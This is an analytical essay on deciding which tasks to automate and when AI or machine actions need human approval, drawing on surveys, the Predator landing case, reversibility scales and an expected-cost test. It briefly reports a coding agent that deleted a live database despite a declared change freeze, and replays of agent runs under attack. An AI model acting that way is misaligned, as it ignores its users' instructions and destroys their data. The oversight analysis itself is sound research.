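Friis and Riley measured objections on principle separately, using seven statements rated from 1 to 7. One was that the job should stay off limits to machines however advanced AI became. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole confidence interval around its average lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12 percent of occupations met that test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on a blog about market design, gives scores from both extremes: 5.91 for clergy,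 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.62 for administrative law judges, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

The headline finding, that most resistance is about performance, is broadly right but slightly oversimplified. In about 42 percent of occupations, automation lacked majority support even when the machine was described as superior, yet only 12 percent of occupations were considered morally repugnant to automate. If those 12 percent all fall within the 42 percent, people neither want automation nor find it inherently wrong in about 30 percent of occupations. They may worry about jobs, or they may not believe the question's description of the machine. The second question also changed both quality and price, so the answers don't show whether respondents wanted better work or cheaper work. The 23,570 ratings average about 25 for each of the 940 occupations, which is enough to show the overall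 pattern but weak evidence about any single occupation.

The ratings are also harder to apply in practice because people rated occupations, while a designer assigns tasks. An administrative law judge decides cases but also schedules hearings, and few people would object to automating the scheduling. Downes and colleagues found that academics and communications professionals drew similar lines between tasks, roughly because they thought AI couldn't do a task or because they thought it shouldn't. One academic was willing to have AI pick out key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because then it "wouldn't be my contribution".

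Much of the public's objection is also to machines working alone. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents in the same Harvard survey endorse AI as a tool that supports human work. Requiring human approval would fit that preference, at least in principle.

If people drop an objection when they imagine a better machine, it was about performance, and test results should eventually settle it. If they still object, the reason may be a matter of principle, but it may also be a union contract or a lawyer's worry about liability, which would remain even with a better machine. To isolate the principle, the questioner has to ask people to suppose that those obstacles are gone too.

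### Precedents and thresholds

It also helps to check whether a comparable organisation already automates the task. If one does, with acceptable results, anyone who claims a technical limit has to explain what is different. The difference may be real, such as worse weather or a slower data link. If nobody automates the task, that is weaker evidence of a technical limit than it seems, because a whole profession can be reluctant.

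Precedents within the same profession are especially useful. Many modern fighters are so unstable that only a computer can keep them flying. Landry points out that the pilot can't do that task, isn't expected to supervise it, and has to eject if the computers fail. Pilots accept this, so when they refuse to automate a different task, a general distrust of computers in the cockpit is unlikely to be the whole reason.

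The most revealing question is whether anyone named in advance a test result that would change the decision. Epoch had set such a standard before it tested Fable 5.1 on a basic chart-making task. The model produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch's staff removed the task from the evaluation, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work.

When nobody can name a test result that would satisfy them, their real reason for objecting may be something else, or they may not have thought about what would be enough. An honest engineer may also be unable to name an achievable result for rare emergencies. Asking for a higher threshold after the machine has met the one the objector named is a clearer sign of reluctance, unless the trial exposed a new danger. The obvious threshold is how often people fail at the same task under the same conditions. Organisations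 often don't know this rate, and measuring it can be more useful than testing the machine again.

### Who loses if the task moves?

People who would lose work, standing or pleasure to an automated system have a reason to find it inadequate. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) offer a way to compare such preferences with what AI can do. They asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. After considering job security and how much they enjoyed the work, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do each task completely for them. Fifty-two AI experts judged how far current systems could do the tasks.

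Together, the ratings sort tasks into four zones. The "green light" zone contains tasks that workers want to hand over and machines can do. The "red light" zone contains tasks that machines can do but workers want to keep, so worker reluctance would show here. Tasks that workers want to hand over but machines can't yet do are research opportunities, held back by a technical limit. Tasks that workers want to keep and machines can't yet do are a low priority.

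Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Their preferences were only weakly related to what machines could do, with a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks when they feared for their jobs (−0.22) and when they enjoyed the work (−0.28). Both correlations are weak, so self-interest explains some of the reluctance but far from all of it. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating just 17.1 percent of tasks. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation".

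In spoken interviews, 28.0 percent of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work. Of these, 45.0 percent mentioned doubts about its accuracy or reliability, 23.0 percent mentioned job loss, and 16.3 percent mentioned its lack of human qualities. Performance was the most common concern, as it was for the public in the Harvard study. Some workers may have given that reason because it was the most respectable one, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have answered frankly because they feared for their jobs or feared surveillance.

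Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same amount for 26.9 percent, and less for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues warn of friction over the first group. For someone assigning approvals, the last group may be more dangerous, because no worker will complain if the check is removed.

The ability ratings date from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so many tasks must have moved into the green and red zones. The experts agreed only moderately, and the survey left out physical work. The four zones will probably last longer than the placement of particular tasks in them.

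If the people who would lose if a task were automated also supply the technical judgement, the organisation needs a second opinion. They may still be right, and they usually know the work best. If nobody would lose and the task still stays with people, the reason is more likely to be habit or a real technical limit. The organisation should also ask who loses if the task isn't automated. They are often patients, passengers or soldiers who have no part in the decision.

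### How the Air Force landed its Predators

In 2009 the US Air Force still landed its MQ-1 Predator, an uncrewed surveillance and attack aircraft, by hand, while the US Army let comparable aircraft land themselves. Since the Army had already automated nearly the same task, the case shows how much we can learn from the diagnostic questions.

GCN, a trade publication on government technology, described both arrangements. A crew at Kandahar in Afghanistan launched each Predator, then handed control by satellite link to pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. After the mission, the Kandahar crew took back control over a local radio link and landed the aircraft. Their commander, Brigadier General Guy Walsh, compared the view to looking through a soda straw and said that the pilot flew with keystrokes instead of a stick and rudder.

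The Army's Shadow drone and its Sky Warrior, a version of the Predator, used the Tactical Automatic Landing System. A radar on the ground tracks a transponder on the aircraft, and software sends commands for speed, pitch and roll to keep the aircraft on its approach path. If a gust pushes it too far off, the software breaks off the landing, brings the aircraft round and tries again.

According to figures the Pentagon released in March 2009, the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the most serious category. Investigators attributed 36 percent of the losses to human error, and 15 percent of the accidents happened during landing.

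John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of weapons buying, complained that the Air Force had left automatic landing out of its budget despite losing a third of its Predators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force had not followed instructions to retrofit the aircraft, and quoted Young's estimate that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses.

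The charge is weaker than it first sounds. *Defense Daily* reported that a third of the fleet was lost in crash landings, but that third includes accidents of every kind. Fifteen percent of 65 aircraft is about ten, and a sixth is about eleven, so Young was assuming that automation would have prevented nearly every landing loss. He also expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut attrition by 25 percent. A Pentagon spokesman then clarified that problems with the ground station caused many of the human-error accidents. A better ground station might have prevented some of them with the pilot still landing the aircraft.

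Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reports that an officer who coordinated the service's uncrewed aircraft replied that it was working to reduce crash landings and would eventually put an autonomous landing feature on its large drones. The Air Force did not defend landing by hand on principle. Walsh told GCN that a Predator that has burned its fuel is so light that landing it is "almost like trying to fly a paper airplane", that the crosswinds were strong, and that the crew couldn't divert to a better runway 20 miles away.

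Those conditions make landing hard, but it isn't obvious that a pilot with a keyboard and a narrow view would handle them better than an automated system. Russ Walker, an executive at AAI, which supplied the Army's control stations, said that the Shadow coped with unpredictable winds and had flown more than 100,000 missions with the landing system. He remembered the system causing very few landing incidents. However, he had an interest in the system's success, was speaking from memory, and was describing an aircraft much smaller than the Predator.

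A proper comparison would use landing losses per thousand landings, for similar aircraft in similar winds, but nobody had one. The Pentagon spokesman said there were no data for comparing the Air Force's losses with the Army's. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) explain in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* that raw loss rates are a poor substitute. Over five years ending in 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, against 1.6 of its A-10 attack jets. But by then the A-10 fleet had flown more than four million hours and the Predator fleet about 140,000, and accident rates generally fall as a type matures. The share of accidents attributed to human error also varies, from 42 to 79 percent in the studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review, though those studies cover different years and sometimes other aircraft.

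The most useful comparison is between two Army aircraft, the Hunter and the Shadow, because it removes the difference between the services. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter by eye. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the FAA, found that human factors played a part in 15 of the Hunter's 32 accidents (47 percent), and almost half of those 15 happened during landing. One cause was that left and right are reversed on the controls when the aircraft flies towards the pilot. Human factors played a part in only 5 of the Shadow's 24 accidents (21 percent).

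One would expect this if automatic landing removes pilots' mistakes, but the automatic system also had its own failures, for which Williams had to add a category. The aircraft also differed in weight, with the Hunter at 1,600 pounds and the Shadow at 330. These figures are shares of accidents, without flight hours or numbers of landings, so they can't show which aircraft landed more safely. An unreliable engine, for example, would lower the Shadow's share of human error by causing more accidents of another kind.

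The technology for automatic landing already existed, so the Predator's lack of it was not a technical limit in the broad sense. Airlines had used automatic landing since the mid-1960s, and in 1984 the Navy had certified a system that landed F/A-18 jets on a moving deck. The Air Force already operated the Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft that landed automatically. There may still have been a narrower limit, if the Predator's airframe and radio link needed a good deal of engineering first. The retrofit would also have cost money and probably taken aircraft away from a war in which commanders wanted more of them. Cost is worth recording as a separate reason because it is neither an inability nor quite a reluctance, and citing it can obscure either one.

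The popular explanation is pilots' professional identity. Two officers, Robert Kinney and David Rayman, make the case in War Room, a journal of the US Army War College. Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew the Predator's first combat deployment in 1995, and the Air Force sent none. A staff of Air Force pilots laughed and made wisecracks when the Navy later briefed them on the aircraft. The Air Force insisted that drone pilots be officers until Congress ordered it to train enlisted ones. This makes it plausible that the pilots who ran the service gave the Predator's problems a low priority. But Kinney and Rayman write about money and careers, not landing, and the service those pilots ran accepted automatic landing on the Global Hawk.

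The Air Force acquired the Predator as a technology demonstration and rushed it into combat. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite research that traces weaknesses in its ground station and early training to that haste. Hand landing may also have been carried over from the demonstrator and kept because nobody had the time or money to revisit it. On this evidence, habit and budget priorities best explain the delay in automating landing, and pilot culture is a likely reason the priority was low.

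The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018. It did later adopt automatic takeoff and landing for the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. This is consistent with the 2009 promise and shows that the Air Force had no lasting objection to a machine landing its aircraft, but how much of the delay was due to engineering remains unclear.

### Whether reluctance is a mistake

Engineers often treat institutional reluctance as an obstacle to overcome once the machine works. The losses caused by waiting support their view. If Young was right, the Air Force lost about eleven aircraft because it landed them by hand. Critics say the slow introduction of automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters led to deaths. Such losses are easy to tolerate because an accident that a machine would have prevented looks like bad luck, and nobody has to answer for it as they would for one the machine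 caused.

A person's presence doesn't guarantee much safety either. Landry observes that society is uneasy about fully automated safety-critical systems even though the human's contribution to safety is unclear, since people are poor at monitoring automation. Reluctance can also perpetuate itself, because an organisation that never lets a machine perform a task never collects the performance record that might change its mind.

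According to Friis and Riley's abstract, the occupations that the public wants to shield from AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ white and female workers. The public doesn't extend the same protection to file clerks. Moral objections to automating the shielded jobs may be sincere and still privilege the people who hold them.

A machine that produces better results on average may still not do the whole task better. Someone who loses a benefits hearing is owed a decision from a person who can be questioned about it and removed for abusing the job. If people stop accepting the rulings, the hearings have failed, even if the rulings are accurate. Human responsibility is part of what such an institution is there to provide. Landing an empty aircraft is different because the purpose is to get it onto the runway intact, and a commander can answer for the decision to use the automatic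 system.

Institutional reluctance also protects against technical limits that nobody can measure. When a machine has an excellent record in ordinary conditions but no record in unusual ones, an institution that hesitates may be right even if it can't explain why. For this sort of reason, Shao and colleagues call workers' resistance a critical input. The people doing a job know about exceptions that no task description lists. This argument justifies a delay while somebody collects the evidence, but it is much weaker if nobody is doing so.

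Whether reluctance to automate a task is justified depends largely on the task's purpose. If the only aim is a physical result, the organisation needs a technical reason for its reluctance and should be able to say what evidence would end it. If the aim includes being answerable to the people affected, an institution can reasonably keep a person in charge even if decisions become somewhat less accurate. It should then estimate the loss of accuracy and ask the people affected whether they accept it. Patients, for example, might or might not accept a few more errors in return for a doctor who must explain the decision, and a profession that never asks them is guessing at their principles.

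## Deciding whether a task needs sign-off

Even if a machine can do a task well enough, whether it should wait for human approval depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the approver would notice the mistake. It also depends on how much time there is, and on whether the law requires, or the people affected want, a person to be accountable for the decision.

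### How much harm a wrong action would do

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out jobs by using other software) into twelve ranked classes. Actions in the lowest class have no side effects. Payments, which are irreversible, and reports to regulators, which have legal effect, are near the top. Changing access rights and creating further agents rank higher still because they increase what the system can do next.

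Judged by the action alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads files is less risky on this scale than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. This ranking is useful because people tend to worry most about the system with the least supervision.

Severity is hard to grade consistently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each department grades its own actions, approval rules will probably differ between departments for no good reason. Written examples of each grade would help keep the grading consistent.

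Nor can severity decide the matter by itself: an emergency reactor shutdown is a drastic step, yet it can't wait for approval.

### Whether anyone could undo it

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because an error that can be undone costs an organisation only money. The paper's example is a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The instruction didn't stop the agent, but the platform recovered the data from a saved copy.

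*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to put it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last requirement once it is delivered, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

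One scale sorts actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. An R1 action can be undone exactly, while an R2 action leaves a limited difference that the responsible party accepts. R4 includes disclosing anything to outsiders and any action the software doesn't recognise. By default, the system asks for approval for actions rated R2 or higher.

Waghmare and Sufi tested parts of the scheme. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the other writer's change. Merging kept the later change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits. An action can therefore become irreversible once other people build on it, so a rating of "can be undone" needs a time limit.

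They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the software would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The software would have paused at that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing. In harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The software would have caught the 11 extra attacks because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data. Nobody was there to answer the approval requests, so the replay can't show how many attacks a person would have refused.

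The class labels are less settled. One of the two authors rated 148 tools with AI assistance, and only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels. Most of the others were higher than the draft labels, partly because they rested on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to approve all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents. According to the newsletter Latent Space, about 73 percent of the agents' calls to other software appeared to have a person involved, but only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. About half the calls were for software engineering, where changes can usually be undone by going back to a saved version, so the irreversible share could be much higher in a hospital or a power station.

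Approval may not be the best safeguard against the worst harms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers harms that are both irreversible and larger than a firm is willing to bear. Detecting such a harm afterwards is no use, so the paper calls for a barrier beforehand. This can be a separate route with its own authorisation, or the agent can be denied permission to take the action at all. Designers sometimes overlook the second option when they argue about who should approve a dangerous action.

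### Whether a person would notice the mistake

An approver can catch only errors that show up in the information available to them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a reference in a scientific paper. The authors, title, journal and year may look normal whether or not the cited work exists. Even ten careful readers can't tell from the paper alone, so someone has to search the literature.

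*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models decisions in which a person sees some features of a case and a machine sees others. Cases that differ in important ways can look identical to the person, who then has to treat them all alike. In the model, people hand over a decision without reviewing it, but approvers face the same difficulty. If a dangerous proposal looks exactly like a hundred safe ones, the approver must either reject them all or let the dangerous one through.

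Before requiring human approval for a task, an organisation should identify the information that would reveal an error and check that the approver will have it. Even then, people can miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which participants overlooked small but consequential mistakes in an agent's record of its work.

In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that use AI, Bara (2026) argues that checking is generally easier than producing, so the approver needn't be better than the machine at the task. For example, a programmer who couldn't write the best sorting algorithm can still verify that it works. This is less obviously true of a medical diagnosis or a threat assessment, where checking the answer may mean doing most of the work again. Bara accepts that sometimes no available reviewer will be able to check the AI's work, and recommends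 automated tests or formal proofs for those cases.

There is also less reason to use a human approver when a program can test the result against a clear standard, because the program is usually faster and doesn't get bored. A human approver adds most when they know something relevant that isn't in the system's data or tests, such as why a customer made an unusual request.

### An expected-cost test

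A single comparison can combine severity, reversibility and the chance of noticing an error. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It weighs the misses and false alarms of each by how serious they are and by how often failures occur. The test below is instead for deciding whether to add a person's approval to a machine that already makes proposals. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has validated it as a decision rule.

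Let q be the share of proposals that are wrong, and L the loss when the system carries out a wrong one. Without approval, the average loss per proposal is q·L. An approver who catches a wrong proposal with probability d reduces this to q·(1 − d)·L, so approval saves q·d·L.

Approval also has costs. The approver rejects a right proposal with probability f, and each such rejection loses B. Since right proposals make up 1 − q of the total, mistaken rejections cost (1 − q)·f·B on average. Review and delay add a cost c every time. Sign-off pays when

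q·d·L > (1 − q)·f·B + c

Suppose 1 percent of proposals are wrong and a wrong action loses $1,000,000. The approver rejects 2 percent of correct proposals, and each of those rejections loses $20,000. Review and delay cost $200 per proposal. The right side is then 0.99 × 0.02 × $20,000 + $200, or $596. The table shows how the answer changes with the approver, the machine and the chance of undoing the action.

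| Case | Saved per proposal | Cost per proposal | Does sign-off pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver catches 60% of errors | $6,000 | $596 | Yes |
| Approver catches 5% of errors | $500 | $596 | No |
| 60% caught, but only 0.1% of proposals are wrong | $600 | $600 | Barely |
| 60% caught, and $5,000 puts a wrong action right | $30 | $596 | No |

Sign-off breaks even when the approver catches about 6 percent of errors. An approver who clicks through a long queue may catch fewer, in which case the organisation loses money on approval even though each error costs a million dollars.

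About two thirds of the $596 comes from mistaken rejections, which organisations easily overlook because they budget for reviewers' time. In aviation, such a rejection can be fatal. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the 2002 collision of two aircraft over southern Germany. Both had a system that coordinates which aircraft should climb and which should descend. One crew descended as instructed, but the other crew also descended, despite being told to climb.

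The third row of the table matters for any organisation whose machines are improving. If a machine starts making a tenth as many errors, the approver can prevent only a tenth as much loss, but reviewing the work takes hardly any less time and effort. An approval rule that was clearly worthwhile when it was written can stop being worthwhile just because the machine has improved.

The formula's weakest point is that it treats d as one fixed number. It assumes that the approver catches errors that cause large losses as often as those that cause small ones. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors, mostly misspelt names, may prevent almost no loss. The catch rate also depends on how many requests the approver receives. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this and finds that sending every action to a person is less safe than sending a selection. Requiring approval for one more task can therefore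 make the approver less likely to catch errors in all the others.

Spending more time on each review can raise d, though the gains are uneven. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers checking AI drafts. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error led to a loss of 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time overall when more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. Reviewers caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught nearly four times as many errors as the average later one, because the reviewers were fairly good at guessing where to look. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason to consider a short, targeted review before committing to a complete one.

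An organisation can also review only some of the proposals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which people review every action if the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it. This matches the test above if the approver catches every error and never rejects a correct proposal, which is optimistic. If the expected harm is lower than the review cost but errors spread through later unreviewed actions, partial review can be cheapest. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best review rate is about a fifth of actions. The example's parameters are assumed rather than estimated from data.

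A system's accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### How much time the approver has

The expected-cost test assumes that the approver can answer in time. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that the criterion published in 2000 considered only accuracy, while a related analysis by Inagaki included how long a response would still help. Under Inagaki's model, the machine takes control when a person can't respond effectively in that time.

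A simple calculation shows how long the officer has to decide. Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second, and must engage it before it comes within 3 km. The missile covers those 12 km in 40 seconds. If the equipment needs 15 seconds to prepare and fire, the officer has 25 seconds to notice the request, understand it and decide. If five missiles arrive together and need separate decisions, the officer has 5 seconds for each.

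These are round, invented figures, but they show how quickly the time for a decision can run out. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the same 12 km in just over 13 seconds, which is less time than the equipment needs. No amount of training would make sign-off possible in that case. The ship would need earlier detection or faster equipment.

Even 25 seconds may not be enough. The officer timed in the Dutch naval work took longer than that on average just to acknowledge a signal, though an incoming missile would presumably get a quicker response. Designers should compare the time available with how long slow responses take under load, because allowing only the average response time would be too short in a large share of cases.

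The time available also affects the catch rate. An officer can press a button within 5 seconds but may have no time to check whether the track is really an airliner, so the arrangement passes the time test but fails the cost test. Asking for a single decision about all five missiles would give the officer 25 seconds, but that decision would also cover any track the system has misidentified.

Civil aviation works with similar margins. According to Inagaki, the collision-avoidance system warns pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and they are expected to respond within 5 seconds. Warnings of high ground come 20 to 30 seconds ahead. A car's collision warning may leave only a few seconds, and most drivers have far less training than pilots.

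### What happens when time runs out

If there is too little time for sign-off, people can pre-authorise the action. Inagaki argues for this using a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. The crew had extended the speed brakes to descend faster. When the ground warning sounded, they pulled up and applied full thrust but didn't retract the brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki thinks automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together, so pilots could approve automatic retraction in advance.

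Pre-authorisation suits that case because the trigger is almost unambiguous. It is riskier when the trigger is a judgement, such as "hostile aircraft". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* restricts pre-authorisation to actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. This rule is reasonable for blocking a suspicious computer, but on a ship under attack it would forbid automatic defensive fire and leave the ship to be hit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is about software and says that physical systems need separate treatment.

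A veto works if the person sees the announcement and has time to object. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. If there isn't time for a veto, the machine can announce the action as it begins, which Inagaki places at level 6.5 on the ten-step scale. The announcement can't prevent a wrong action, but it keeps the pilot from being surprised by the aircraft's behavior.

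In office software, users can have a veto that they are unlikely to be able to use in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying users of medium-risk actions and allowing perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. It also says users can review these notices asynchronously, meaning whenever it suits them, but a user who reads a notice after the cancellation period can no longer stop the action.

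The remaining option is a safe default, in which the system does nothing or moves to a safe condition if nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the system either ends the action or puts it on hold if a request goes unanswered. The paper's examples of actions that need approval include restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Leaving the process stopped is usually safe, though expensive.

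Some decisions have no safe default. If an engine fails during takeoff, the pilot must either stop on the remaining runway or continue into the air, and either choice can be fatal. The standard rule is to stop below a certain speed, called V1, and to continue once the aircraft has reached it. In a paper published in 2000, Inagaki used a probability model to prove that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make this decision. The pilot should decide well below V1. Very close to V1, if the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed, the computer should decide. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that who should decide can change within a few seconds, even for the same task.

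The cost test can also be used to decide whether the system should act or hold when nobody answers. On average, acting loses q·L and holding loses (1 − q)·B. With the earlier figures, acting loses $10,000 and holding loses $19,800, so the system should go ahead. But approvers may fail to answer because a case looks odd, so unanswered proposals may be wrong more often than others. If more than about 2 percent of them are wrong, holding is cheaper. An organisation should therefore measure the error rate among unanswered requests separately.

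### Whether someone must answer for the decision

If a law requires a person's signature, the organisation must obtain it whatever the result of the cost test. Many rules require less than a signature. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires designers to make high-risk systems open to effective human oversight. According to Li and colleagues, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations and stop it. They can do both without approving each action.

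An organisation can be responsible for what an automated system does even if nobody signed off on it. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline didn't allow. No employee had approved the answer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible.

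*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people must decide what a system is for, answer for what it does and be able to stop it, but that they can do all this without approving individual actions. Bara similarly wants a named owner for every piece of AI output, but doesn't require the owner to read all of it. Accountability without individual approval is often better when the public wants somebody to blame or to compensate them. It is less satisfactory when the person affected wants someone to consider their particular case, as in a benefits hearing.

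A person who signs off on a task may also be less responsible for the outcome than they appear. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a measure of how much a person contributes to an outcome. In the model, that share shrinks as the machine gets better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, and grows as the person gets better at it. A person who is much worse at this than the machine will mostly follow it. Li and colleagues warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they had no real power to control.

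### Objections that have no price

Expected cost can't settle a principled objection, because the formula counts only wrong actions, mistaken rejections and the cost of review. Someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person objects to its correct decisions too. If the machine made no errors, q would be zero and approval would save nothing, so the test would always lead to removing approval, but this person would still want a human to decide.

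An economist might represent the wrong of letting a machine decide by adding a charge for every action it takes without approval. But no performance record contains the right figure, so whoever set the charge would determine which tasks need approval. Many people who object to machines deciding would also deny that any sum could compensate for the wrong. And the charge would disappear whenever someone pressed the approval button, even if they never looked at the screen, which is unlikely to be what the objectors meant by human control.

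The test still gives an estimate of the cost of respecting the objection. With an approver who catches 5 percent of errors, sign-off loses $96 per proposal, or $960,000 a year for 10,000 proposals. A legislature might reasonably accept that cost, but it should also ask who bears it, because the formula adds up everyone's losses without distinguishing a company's shareholders from its patients.

### Three decision tables from 2026

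Several authors have turned criteria like these into tables that assign a level of human involvement. Bara's matrix is for teams doing office and software work. Li and colleagues propose five tiers for AI systems generally, and one task can belong to several tiers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets maximum levels of automation for software security.

| | Delegation matrix | Five tiers | Security levels |
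|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How well defined and checkable the task is, consequences, the AI's record on it | How checkable the output is, chain length and irreversibility, disputed goals, accountability | Consequences, reversibility, time, independent checks, exposure to attackers |
| When a person approves each result | Mainly when consequences are high, or medium with a shorter record | When governing rules require an answerable person | When consequences are high or reversal is hard, and there is time |
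| How it treats short deadlines | No separate criterion | Automatic safeguards | Limits set in advance, or no automation |

Competent people could follow three published tables and arrive at three different arrangements for the same task. For example, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires a person to approve AI-written code that controls how users log in to a system. In Bara's matrix, a mistake in this code would have high consequences, so a person reviews the finished code if checking it is easy, or writes it with AI assistance if checking takes some effort. Under the five tiers, sampled audits may be enough unless a law or regulator requires a signature for release.

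The matrix is the most cautious about high consequences, requiring full human review even of a well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI has a long record. It therefore can't be used to identify when the AI has improved enough to make approval a waste of money. The matrix also has gaps. In Bara's own example, a script that moves live data has high consequences, and the AI has only an "emerging" record on such work. The team lets the AI assist, although the matrix's only row for an emerging record would exclude AI from a high-consequence task.

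*Builder, Defender, Breaker* comes closest to the criteria above and is the only one of the three that compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. The paper defines time-criticality as available time divided by review time, so a short deadline gives a low number, but its table labels a short deadline "high", which could mislead anyone who copies the rule.

For long chains of work, the five-tier scheme includes a formula for how often to check. If each step is right with probability p, the chance that n steps in a row are right is at least p to the power n. With p = 0.95, that chance falls below one half after 13 steps, so someone or something should check at least every 13 steps. Li and colleagues calculate that if each check corrects an error 99 percent of the time, a 100-step task checked this way has at most a 3.8 percent risk that some checkpoint leaves an error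 in place. If checks succeed only 60 percent of the time, this upper limit rises to about 82 percent.

None of the three tables comes with a trial showing that people who use it assign approvals better than people who don't. Bara demonstrates the matrix on an invented software team, calls its thresholds reasoned estimates and leaves field testing to future work. Li and colleagues prove their formal results and draw on other researchers' data, but the grades of high, medium and low are judgements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new experiment, but it offers the hypothesis that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of them catches more errors than asking a person to approve each one. If that is right, a company with thousands of decisions a day should drop most of its sign-offs and have reviewers audit samples instead, except where a single error would do too much harm if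 discovered only afterwards.

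## Making the approval a real check

Where sampling isn't enough, an organisation depends on someone catching a wrong action before it takes effect, and people often miss it. An approver can approve requests for years without reading them, and the log will look the same as a careful approver's.

The best-studied cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction despite contradictory evidence, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Approving a bad request is an error of commission, as when a Patriot crew fires at a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled a missile. Sign-off does not prevent errors of omission, because a system that fails to detect a problem never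 sends a request about it.

### Students, pilots and a faulty aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

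Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 41 percent. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the aided students also followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them showed the right answer.

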